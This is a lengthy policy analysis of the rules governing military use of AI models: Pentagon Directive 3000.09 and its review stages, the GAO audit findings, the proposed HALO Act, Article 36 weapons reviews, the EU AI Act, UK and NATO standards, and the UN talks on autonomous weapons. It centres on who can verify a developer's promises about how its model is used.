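The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official separate from the programmes that build weapons, is the nearest thing to an outside examiner. The director approves test plans and judges results, but only for major programmes and others under the office's oversight. For smaller projects, this work falls more to the military service that wants the weapon.

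Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding (making the weapon available for operational use).

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; the vice chairman |
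| Human judgement | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations have shown that the system, training and procedures allow it |
| Testing | Plans are in place | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Failures | The design minimizes their likelihood and consequences | Safeguards and monitoring are in place, and tests show that engineers can correct faults quickly |
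| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

These requirements are demanding, and reviewers must see results at the second review, whereas they accept plans at the first. But everyone involved works for the government, and members of the working group that advises the three officials must all be federal employees or serving military personnel. The directive gives the developer of a language model inside the weapon no right to learn that a review took place or what the reviewers concluded.

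A previously approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. For example, a military service might replace the language model that interprets commands for an approved drone swarm. The change might be minor, or it might alter which orders the swarm accepts. The service makes the first judgement about this and can ask the working group for advice, but the directive does not require it to.

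### Exceptions, waivers and the 2026 revision

Four kinds of weapon skip the senior review, though they must still meet the testing rules:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases, vehicles or ships with people aboard from sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects such as missiles;
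- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and uncrewed vessels by firing at objects;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

The second exception makes sense because a ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a salvo of missiles. The first is probably the most important for AI suppliers, and it raises the problem of intent again. Pentagon guidance must require programmes to document why a weapon qualifies for an exception. An auditor with access could read that document, but a developer or a member of the public usually couldn't get it.

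The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". This waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing rules, but the waiver board that Hegseth ordered in January might be able to set them aside.

President Trump then ordered an update to the directive. *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which he signed on June 5, 2026, gave the secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue it and called for yearly reviews to keep up with AI. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while the update was pending, urged the department to use it to tighten the definitions, because "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and officials and commentators routinely confuse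 the narrower terms.

In a letter of June 12, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. A yearly revision also matters for OpenAI's contract, because its undated ban on independently directing weapons might narrow each time the Pentagon loosened the policy.

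The presidential memorandum also restricts vendors from disabling, degrading or materially modifying AI systems, and requires agencies to test the systems for security and reliability, according to the law firm summary Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Anthropic had said in its own defence that it had no kill switch. A similar assurance is becoming a condition of doing business for later suppliers, and government testers would check it.

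Outsiders know little about how the directive works in practice. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about the directive's applications. Outsiders don't have even a count of the reviews, refusals and waivers, so they cannot tell whether the senior review stops bad weapons or only delays them.

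### The responsible AI tenets

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons. The Pentagon also has a looser set of commitments for AI in general, which it calls Responsible AI. These began in February 2020 with five ethical principles: AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In May 2021 the deputy secretary of defense issued a memo that added six "foundational tenets" for putting the principles into practice.

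- **Governance**: the department and its components should have clear oversight and accountability.
- **Warfighter trust**: training, testing and real-time monitoring should give users good reason to rely on a system.
- **Product and acquisition life cycle**: officials should manage risk from design through to use.
- **Requirements validation**: the formal requirements for AI products should include responsible AI.
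- **Ecosystem**: the department should work with industry, universities and allies.
- **Workforce**: it should train and recruit people who can do all this.

None of the six tenets requires a vendor to document anything. They are instructions to Pentagon officials, and a vendor can ignore them without breaking its contract unless an official turns them into contract requirements. For example, if the Army's specification for a target-recognition tool requires a confidence score with every detection and a log of every operator's response, the supplier has to build those features and show that they work.

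Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit described below, called the tenets "a memo, right, at the end of the day" in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). They do not have the standing of a department instruction. The rules for weapons are stricter than her remark suggests. Before an autonomous weapon that uses AI can enter service, Directive 3000.09 requires senior reviewers to verify that its use will be consistent with the ethical principles and with a 2022 plan for implementing Responsible AI. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's own records showed 29 of the plan's 64 lines of effort unfinished in April 2026, so reviewers are supposed to verify consistency with a plan that the department has not fully carried out.

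Hegseth's January 2026 strategy also changed what Responsible AI requires by adding his demand for models without usage policy constraints. Under this strategy, a developer's use restriction counts against the product, though it might once have looked like support for responsible use.

### What the October 2026 procurement guidance asks of vendors

On October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, the Pentagon's principal director for pricing, contracting and acquisition policy, issued guidance that requires AI vendors to provide documentation. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the guidance's three templates. The office that wants an AI product uses the first to select the transparency requirements for the purchase. The second is standard wording that lists the documents bidders must provide. The third is contract language that makes the requirements enforceable.

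The guidance covers only two principles, both from Trump's 2025 executive order. "Truth-seeking" means that a language model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into its answers. Complying with the White House directives is mandatory, but each part of the Pentagon can adapt the wording to its purchase and the level of risk.

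A vendor could satisfy these requirements without documenting how often its model misidentifies a vehicle, what the model's outputs are used for, or whether a person approves a strike. The truth-seeking principle has some military value because intelligence analysts need a model that indicates when the evidence is thin, and documents showing how a developer trained and tested for that would be useful. But the guidance does not verify any of the best-known promises about surveillance or weapons.

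The guidance is most useful because it makes documentation a formal part of a bid, which lets a buyer compare vendors, and turns the documents into contract obligations. The Pentagon could use the same three templates for test results, version records or logs of use. The guidance also warns that contractors closer to the original developer will generally have more information about a model. A buyer dealing with an integrator such as Palantir may therefore need to ask the developer for documents as well.

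### What government auditors found

The best evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its own commitments comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO published *Artificial Intelligence* on October 14, 2026, after a two-year audit that a Senate committee had requested.

GAO surveyed 10 parts of the Pentagon: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. An official from each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, which carries out multi-step tasks with limited supervision. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), the survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, and GAO's project summaries reflected information up to March 2026.

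| Survey response | Projects out of 10 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The office had identified risks in operational use | 6 | How serious the risks were and whether anyone reduced them |
| No requirements aligned with the tenets | 4 | Whether the product itself was unsafe |
| The official did not know whether monitoring would continue after deployment | 3 | Whether someone else had planned it |
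| The component had set up oversight bodies in its guidance, or begun to | 9 | Whether those bodies had ever stopped or changed a project |

Six officials said their offices had identified risks, as competent teams should. The other four said theirs had identified none, which might mean that their projects were safer or at an earlier stage, or that their teams had not looked as hard. The lack of aligned requirements in four projects is more worrying than the identified risks for anyone trying to verify a vendor's assurance, because requirements define what the vendor has to prove. For example, a tester can check whether a target-recognition tool meets an error rate only if the requirements state one.

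Seven officials said monitoring would happen, and the three "don't know" answers are not evidence that it won't. But monitoring usually needs preparation, because someone has to decide which outputs to log, where to store the logs and who will read them. If an official helping to build a system does not know whether anyone will monitor it, the system may lack the necessary features.

GAO reviewed 10 AI projects. Pentagon officials told GAO that the department had reported 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, and thought the true number was probably higher. GAO warned that its results do not generalize to the rest. The sample was small, and GAO took one project from each component regardless of how many that component had. Even if GAO had drawn the 10 at random, finding a problem in three of them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, at the 95 percent confidence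 level. The findings do not establish that 30 percent of Pentagon AI projects lack a monitoring plan, or even that these three do, since the officials said only that they did not know.

Even a survey this small can disprove a general assurance. GAO found four military AI projects without requirements based on the Responsible AI tenets, which is enough to refute a claim that every project has them. The survey can also reveal practical obstacles that a count would miss. The Marine Corps reported that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, according to Bot Mutiny, and the Air Force reported that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Directive 3000.09 calls for weapon technologies that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. If the Air Force's problem extends to the models in weapons, the Pentagon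 cannot meet its own rule without getting more information from suppliers.

Officials answered the survey months before the January 2026 strategy, so their answers describe oversight before Hegseth's push for speed and cannot be used to measure the effects of that push.

GAO's findings about the Pentagon's central oversight do not depend on the sample. In 2023 the department authorized 10 posts for its Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganization. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved the division's parent office, the CDAO, down a level, so its head now reports to an under secretary instead of the deputy secretary.

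The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four components told GAO that they had problems during those months that collaboration could have helped with. The Air Force, for example, was building its own governance structure and had trouble learning what others did. The council has resumed its meetings, but it has no charter that defines members' roles or how often it meets, and GAO judged that it could stop meeting again.

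GAO recommended a charter and action on the staffing shortage, and the Pentagon agreed to both by email. A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had made neither change by October 22, only eight days after the report came out. GAO will mark the recommendations as met after it confirms what the Pentagon did. This is full verification, because GAO does not rely on the Pentagon's word alone. But GAO audits the government, so it can check a developer's promise only where the Pentagon holds evidence about it.

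Contracts help determine how much evidence a buyer has about an AI system. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, using 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. Four of the purchases were the Pentagon's. GAO found that none of the agencies systematically collected lessons from buying AI, including which contract terms worked for testing or for data rights (what a buyer may do with the data and software involved). Officials said their agencies' policies did not require them to. All four agencies agreed to change this.

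The omission could cause serious problems. Suppose the Navy buys a target-recognition service and forgets to secure the right to see the developer's test results. If the tool then mistakes fishing boats for patrol craft, the Navy can run its own tests but may be unable to find out whether the developer knew of the fault. If the Navy doesn't record the lesson, the Army may sign the same terms the following year. The risk is greater when an agency buys AI as a continuing service, as some in the study did, because the vendor may change the model during the contract.

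The April study also shows how little outsiders can find out about where the military uses AI. Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses, but the Pentagon is exempt. GAO chose its four military cases with the help of a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. A journalist trying to confirm that a developer's model was not used in a certain kind of project would not have that list, and even the department's own count of 378 is probably incomplete.

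### State laws on frontier developers

Some states regulate developers directly. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, requires them to report critical incidents within 72 hours and carries fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July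 2026).

These laws apply to the company, so a developer that also sells to the Pentagon is still subject to them. But their coverage of military use is much more limited. SB 53 excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. More generally, the US Constitution prevents states from regulating federal operations, and a state-mandated auditor has no right to enter a classified network. The state might never learn of an incident on such a network, either because the developer could not see it or because the details were secret.

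The laws could still produce evidence about a model before delivery. A published framework may describe how a company tests for dangerous abilities, and from 2028 an auditor in Illinois might check whether the company follows it. This evidence is less informative about the military's version of a model the more that version differs from the public one. For a custom model such as Claude Gov, a buyer would want to know whether the audit covered the custom version. The laws address catastrophic safety failures, so a developer could do well in an audit even if its customer was breaking limits on surveillance.

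### Proposals in Congress

Congress has more power to make the Pentagon produce evidence, and has used a little of that power. The defence authorization act for fiscal 2024 requires the secretary of defence to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports to the committees through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. These requirements give some legislators information that the public lacks, but the Pentagon can still rewrite the directive.

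Lawmakers are considering firmer rules. In the summer of 2026 a Senate panel approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The provisions would most naturally go in the authorization act for fiscal 2027, the yearly law that sets defence policy. The panel's vote does not bind the Pentagon, and the Senate and House often change or drop provisions when they negotiate the final text.

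The most detailed proposal is a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act. Senator Adam Schiff introduced it on June 8, three days after Trump ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09. Much of the bill would write the directive's requirements into law, including the two-stage senior review, so that the Pentagon could no longer remove them by itself. It would also freeze the ethical principles and the 2022 plan as they stood on January 1, 2025, and require 30 days' public notice before any revision takes effect. Anyone could read the terms of this freeze, unlike the one OpenAI describes in its contract.

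The bill goes further than the directive in several places. It would make a named commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed to choosing the target. An uncrewed weapon that lost its communications could select and engage only targets that an authorized operator had already chosen. That choice can apparently be broad, because the clause mentions "general classes or specific types of targets" as well as individual targets. The valley drone could probably keep attacking after its radio link failed, since its commander had already chosen armoured vehicles as the target type.

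Three provisions concern evidence.

Each system would have to create and keep records of target selection data, "decision logic" and the actions of its human operators. The records would have to be "sufficiently detailed to enable post-engagement review of compliance".

Cleared Pentagon personnel would have to be able to audit a system's technologies and data sources, and get explanations of them, "to the greatest extent possible".

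The bill would require the Pentagon to continuously monitor a system and its surroundings for changes that call for new tests or a new legal review. The directive already requires something similar, but the bill would put the requirement into law and add monitoring of whether the system still complies with the law. If their projects were AI weapons, the three officials who told GAO that they did not know about monitoring would then need to find out.

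The record-keeping rule would help verification the most. At present, a developer that promises "a person selects the target" has to trust the military's description of how operators work. Under the bill, a reviewer could compare what the system recommended with what the operator saw, did and rejected. Recording a language model's decision logic would be harder. A log can preserve the model's version, its input and its answer, which a reviewer could use to repeat the test. The model's written explanation of its answer is weaker evidence, because it may not describe how the model reached that answer.

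The bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI to generate, recommend or engage targets. This seems to include some targeting software, but only if the software counts as part of a weapon system. The bill could therefore exclude a headquarters tool that suggests targets for a planner to pass on, along with the tool's records. The audit provision gives access to Pentagon staff, not to the developers whose promises are at stake. The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee, and Schiff will have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

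## Rules in other countries and in international law

The HALO Act would bind only one government. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, comes closest to a worldwide duty to examine new weapons. It requires member states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law, a process called a weapons review. Laws written specifically for AI are much newer, and most do not cover the armed forces.

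### Weapons reviews under Article 36

A state must review a weapon during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption". A country that buys a drone from abroad must therefore do its own review rather than simply rely on the seller's. The reviewer has to determine whether using the weapon would be illegal "in some or all circumstances". The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol limits the question to normal, expected use, since people can misuse almost any weapon.

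More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, China, the UK and every member of the European Union. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Türkiye have not. The Pentagon has reviewed weapons since the 1970s under its own policy, so an official could change the duty to review them without amending a treaty.

States disagree about whether the duty to conduct reviews also binds states outside the treaty as customary law, which develops from states' consistent practice. In September 2026, Türkiye told the UN expert group on autonomous weapons that each state should conduct reviews "in accordance with its own obligations". According to the UN transcript, Türkiye also refused to treat the group's wording as evidence of settled customary law. Even among the treaty's members, only a minority have publicly described a formal review procedure.

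A reviewer first asks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does for blinding lasers. The next questions are whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether it is indiscriminate, meaning that its users cannot aim it at a specific military target or limit its effects. For a weapon that uses AI to recognise targets, the answer to the last question depends heavily on how often the software makes mistakes. Much of the evidence would have to come from the model's developer:

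- the exact version under review, and which later changes the developer would regard as significant;
- test results on the task itself, such as how often the model labels an ambulance as a military truck at night or in snow;
- how much its answers vary when a user repeats or rewords a request;
- where the training data came from, because a model trained on European vehicles may do badly elsewhere;
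- faults the developer already knows about.

A developer's assurances about a model are not enough for a weapons review, which has to examine the whole system in its expected use. For example, a detector might find 95 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flag 2 percent of civilian ones. In a valley with 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles, it would flag 19 of the military ones and about 20 of the civilian ones, so roughly half of its alerts would be wrong. On a front line that civilians have left, almost all of its alerts would be right. The developer can supply the two error rates, but only the military knows what traffic to expect and how operators will weed out false alerts. A developer that advertised its model as "Article 36 compliant" would therefore be making a claim that the model alone cannot support.

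A SIPRI event note published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, places legal reviews and assurance work at the procurement stage. That is also when a buyer has the most power to insist on test results. Updates after procurement are harder to handle. In its December 2025 draft, the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) asks states to review modifications that have "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Each state would decide for itself whether an update met that threshold. For a language model, this is as hard to judge as whether an update requires retesting under Directive 3000.09.

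Governments seldom publish review results. Article 36 does not require them to, and a review may describe weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Many governments also treat legal advice as confidential, and a supplier may object to the release of its trade secrets. The expert group's draft encourages states to exchange "relevant practices", but only voluntarily and subject to national security and "commercial restrictions on proprietary information". A state could meet that request by describing its procedure without releasing a review. Outsiders often cannot find out whether a particular review took place, and no international body checks whether states carry out reviews.

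### Software that only recommends targets

Article 36 does not define "weapon, means or method of warfare", and states have not agreed on whether the phrase covers decision-support software. One view is that it does not, because the software only informs a person, as a map or radio does. This view holds that the person then chooses the attack, lawful or unlawful, and that the state has already reviewed the weapon used. It also holds that a duty to review every tool that informs an attack would soon cover spreadsheets and weather forecasts.

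The opposing argument is that the words "means or method" must cover more than weapons, or they would add nothing. A method of warfare includes the way an armed force uses its weapons. If software determines which buildings a planner looks at and in what order, it affects who dies even though a person approves each strike. The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska has made a similar argument for reviewing AI decision support.

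The second argument is stronger for some tools than for others. Maven's single screen for choosing a target and ordering the strike is hard to separate from the method of attack. A chatbot that summarises intelligence reports for the same headquarters is much less closely connected to any particular strike, although an error in its summary could still contribute to one.

A state that leaves such software out of its weapons reviews still has duties when it attacks. Article 57 of the same protocol requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is military. A commander who relies on a model's recommendation without knowing the model's error rate may struggle to show that the force did this. But the question comes up separately for each strike, after the state has bought the software, and often only once something has gone wrong.

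### The European Union's AI Act

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes AI systems that companies or governments market, deploy or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion depends on the system's purpose, so it applies to private contractors as well as armies.

The word "exclusively" matters when a company has both civilian and military customers. The Act's preamble sets out how the exclusion applies to mixed uses. If a company sells the same image-analysis system to armies and farmers, it must comply with the Act, but the armies' use of the system remains outside it. If an army later adopts a system built for farmers, the army's use is also outside the Act. A military system comes under the Act if a city's police start to use it, because the exclusion does not cover law enforcement.

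The Act also regulates general-purpose models separately from the systems that companies build with them. A provider that puts such a model on the EU market must do four main things:

1. write technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office, or to national authorities, on request;
2. give a shorter set of information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems;
3. adopt a policy for complying with copyright law;
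4. publish a summary of the content used for training.

The documentation must describe the model's architecture, its intended tasks, how the provider tested it and its acceptable use policy. This information would give a weapons reviewer a good start. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

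These duties still apply to a model on the civilian market if it is also sold to militaries. The AI Office could therefore ask for evidence about the same weights that are used in a targeting tool. It could check whether the provider's documents accurately describe the model, but it has no power to check whether an army follows the acceptable use policy they contain. It is unclear whether a provider must report a fatal error in military use as a serious incident, because the system that failed is outside the Act, and the provider may never hear of the error.

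The EU AI Act does not make clear whether a custom model sold only to defence ministries needs documentation. Article 2(3) excludes "AI systems" but does not mention general-purpose models, so a literal reader could argue that the documentation is still required. A ministry would reply that the Act leaves national security to member states, and this reading fits the purpose of the exclusion better. If it is right, the version that most needs checking may have the fewest required documents. An audit under Illinois law that covered only a developer's public models would leave a similar gap.

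Providers of open-source models have fewer duties. They need not write the technical documentation or supply information to integrators if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They still need the copyright policy and the public training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. A defence contractor that adapts a smaller open model could therefore start without the test records that a provider of a closed model must keep. The contractor can run its own tests on the weights, which a customer of a closed model often cannot do, but testing will not reliably reveal what was in the training data.

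A provider that bans military use in its licence could lose the exemption, since the licence is supposed to allow free use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines allow some narrow limits based on safety. To keep the exemption, a provider with a blanket military ban would have to argue that the ban was such a limit.

The EU has one rule aimed directly at autonomous weapons, and it restricts funding. The 2021 regulation that created the European Defence Fund, which pays for joint military research, bars support for developing lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control" over decisions to strike people. The Commission screens proposals with help from independent ethics experts, who can examine a project before it starts, a rare opportunity in this field. The rule covers only projects that apply to the fund, so a member state can still pay for the same weapon itself.

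### The Council of Europe, the UK and NATO

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and governments outside Europe can join. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" from its scope. The organisation's founding statute contains the same exclusion, so the negotiators had little choice. The exemption for national security is more limited. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their security interests, such as an intelligence agency's use of a model for mass surveillance, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights obligations.

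Britain has no general AI statute like the EU's. Its main rules for military AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a policy the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. The policy applies to AI across the ministry, including tools that are not weapons. It therefore covers software that recommends targets to a headquarters planner, which the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 may not cover.

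JSP 936 puts five ethical principles into practice: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Each main part of the UK Ministry of Defence must have a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess a system's ethical and safety risks throughout its life, and riskier projects need more senior approval. In practice, this means suppliers are asked for evidence. For example, a team cannot judge the reliability of a bought-in model without test results, so it has to get them from the developer or run its own tests.

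Like Directive 3000.09, the policy binds a supplier only as far as the contract repeats its requirements, and it gives neither the supplier nor the public a right to see a completed assessment. Britain is also a party to Additional Protocol I, and military lawyers carry out Britain's weapons reviews. The government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them, but its phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" is as open-ended as the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

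NATO adopted six principles of responsible use for AI in 2021, including lawfulness, traceability and reliability. In February 2023 its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard that would let companies and governments check AI projects against those principles. NATO hoped to finish the standard that year but does not appear to have published a completed version. Meanwhile, in March 2025, it completed the purchase of a version of the Maven AI system for its operational command.

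AQAP-2110, NATO's general quality standard for defence contracts, gives government quality inspectors access to the places where a supplier does the contracted work and to the information they need to check it. An inspector could use that access to check whether an integrator tested the version it delivered and recorded later changes. However, the standard was not written for language models. An inspection can show that a company followed its own testing process, but the standard sets no error rate for target recognition. It would also apply to the original developer only if the integrator's contract passed the requirement down.

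### China

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the internet regulator. The measures do not mention the armed forces, and they exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. That exclusion would be enough to exempt a model built for a military headquarters.

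Other Chinese laws leave military matters to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The Data Security Law, for example, has the commission write separate rules for military data. No rules on military AI are public, but the commission publishes few of its regulations, so some may exist. Without public rules, foreign governments and a Chinese developer's civilian customers have nothing to check the army's conduct against.

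In 2021 China called for human control over AI weapons. A 2022 Chinese working paper described unacceptable autonomous weapons by five features: they are lethal, involve no human throughout their operation, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and can evolve beyond human expectations. A weapon would apparently need all five to be unacceptable, so the drone that hunts armoured vehicles in a valley would not meet the description if its operator could call it back. China is bound by Article 36, but it has not published enough about its weapons reviews for outsiders to judge how it conducts them.

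### Talks at the United Nations

International talks on autonomous weapons take place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. The convention's expert group worked for three years on the elements of a possible agreement and adopted a report on September 4, 2026. The group's chair told a later meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that the elements covered a description of the weapons, the laws of war, human control and judgement, ways of reducing risk, and accountability.

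The final text was weaker than earlier drafts. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Washington Post, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day. They removed requirements that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable" and that people review AI-identified targets before an attack, along with a provision on ethical considerations. The Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the closed talks. Austria publicly supported part of this account, complaining that "a few delegations", which it did not name, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

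The rule on human review would have been the most useful of the deleted provisions for checking a developer's promise. An army that had to review each AI-identified target would have had a reason to record who reviewed it and when. Testers would have needed measurable thresholds to apply the terms "predictable" and "reliable", but requiring those qualities would at least have obliged a state to have test results. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was still enough to start negotiations.

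The convention's review conference in Geneva in November was to decide whether to start negotiations. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that a majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol, and that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was sufficient. Russia had also said at the September meeting that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. If every state chooses its own form of control, other states have no common requirement to verify.

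Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the expert group's mandate was weakened on the last night of the conference. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, November 21, the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. Løvold, who favours a treaty, calls the result non-committal, while the Swiss president of the conference called it a "significant step forward". The group must now draft an instrument by the end of 2028, and only then will states decide whether it should be binding. Any member can still block the text or keep it voluntary.

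States that want a treaty could move the talks to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for a resolution that arranged further consultations on autonomous weapons. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 156 to 5 for a new resolution, with Russia and the United States among those against. A separate resolution in 2024 dealt with military AI more broadly. None of these resolutions binds states. A treaty negotiated through the Assembly would bind the states that joined, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay out, as nuclear powers did with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

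The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain cover more than autonomous weapons, so their scope is closer to what most developers sell. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of voluntary principles, but the United States and China did not. The principles supported human responsibility, risk assessments and testing, and encouraged governments to share information about their national oversight where security allowed.

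None of these UN or summit texts provides for verification by anyone outside the state concerned. The expert group's December 2025 draft called for testing and for "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate possible violations, which leaves each state to investigate its own forces. The chair's account of the adopted elements mentions no inspections. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the report should require states to share source code, training data or proprietary technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, has an organisation that inspects declared factories. Even if researchers perfect the chips proposed for proving that a drone needs a human in the loop, these texts would not give a state the right to demand that proof.

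In March 2026, Chatham House's *Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* argued that contract negotiations were settling the most consequential limits on AI, while international frameworks remained voluntary. The outcome in Geneva supports this claim for AI-specific rules. But the laws of war are binding and govern an attack whatever software helped to plan it, so the argument goes too far if it suggests that no binding law applies. These laws bind states and the people who fight, and do not enforce a software company's promises.

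### The rules compared

The table shows what an outsider could expect from the main sets of rules. It omits the Council of Europe's convention because that convention creates no duties for national defence.

| Jurisdiction | Who bears the duty | What evidence must exist | Who may see it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Pentagon officials | Test results and legal reviews for weapons that the rules cover | Pentagon reviewers; GAO and Congress in part | Officials can withhold approval; outsiders have no set remedy |
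| European Union | Providers of general-purpose models, unless they supply only the military | Technical documentation, with fewer records for most open models; risk assessments for the most powerful | The AI Office; integrators see a shorter version | Fines on the provider; none for military use |
| United Kingdom | Ministry of Defence teams and senior officers | Risk assessments and test evidence; weapons reviews | The ministry | Officials can withhold approval or use contract remedies |
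| China | Providers of public AI services; military duties mostly unpublished | Security assessments and algorithm filings for some public services | Civilian regulators | Penalties for public services; unknown for the military |
| NATO contracts that apply AQAP-2110 | The supplier | Quality plans, test and change records | Government quality inspectors | Contract remedies |
| Members of Additional Protocol I | The state | A legal determination, in no set form | Whoever the state chooses | The state is responsible under international law, but no body inspects |

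In a hypothetical case, a Californian developer sells a logistics company in Hamburg a closed model powerful enough to count as a systemic risk in the EU. An integrator builds the same model into a tool that recommends targets, and sells the tool to the German, British and American armies. The developer's standard policy requires a person to select every target.

**Germany.** The EU AI Act covers the model because it is sold for civilian use, so the developer must keep documentation, test for serious risks and give the AI Office evidence on request. The integrator can ask for a shorter set of information and pass it to the army's lawyers. The Act does not cover the army's tool itself. Germany must conduct a weapons review if it treats the tool as a means or method of warfare, but it need not tell the developer what it decides.

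In Britain, JSP 936 applies even if the Ministry of Defence regards the tool as ordinary decision support. The project team has to assess the tool and will probably want the developer's error rates. Documents written for the EU's AI Office could save time, but EU law gives the British team no right to them, so it must get them through its contract.

The U.S. Army may decide that a headquarters tool is not part of a weapon system, in which case the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 do not apply. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the developer's rule about selecting targets would not apply either. The same tool could then be subject to a use restriction in two armies but not in the third.

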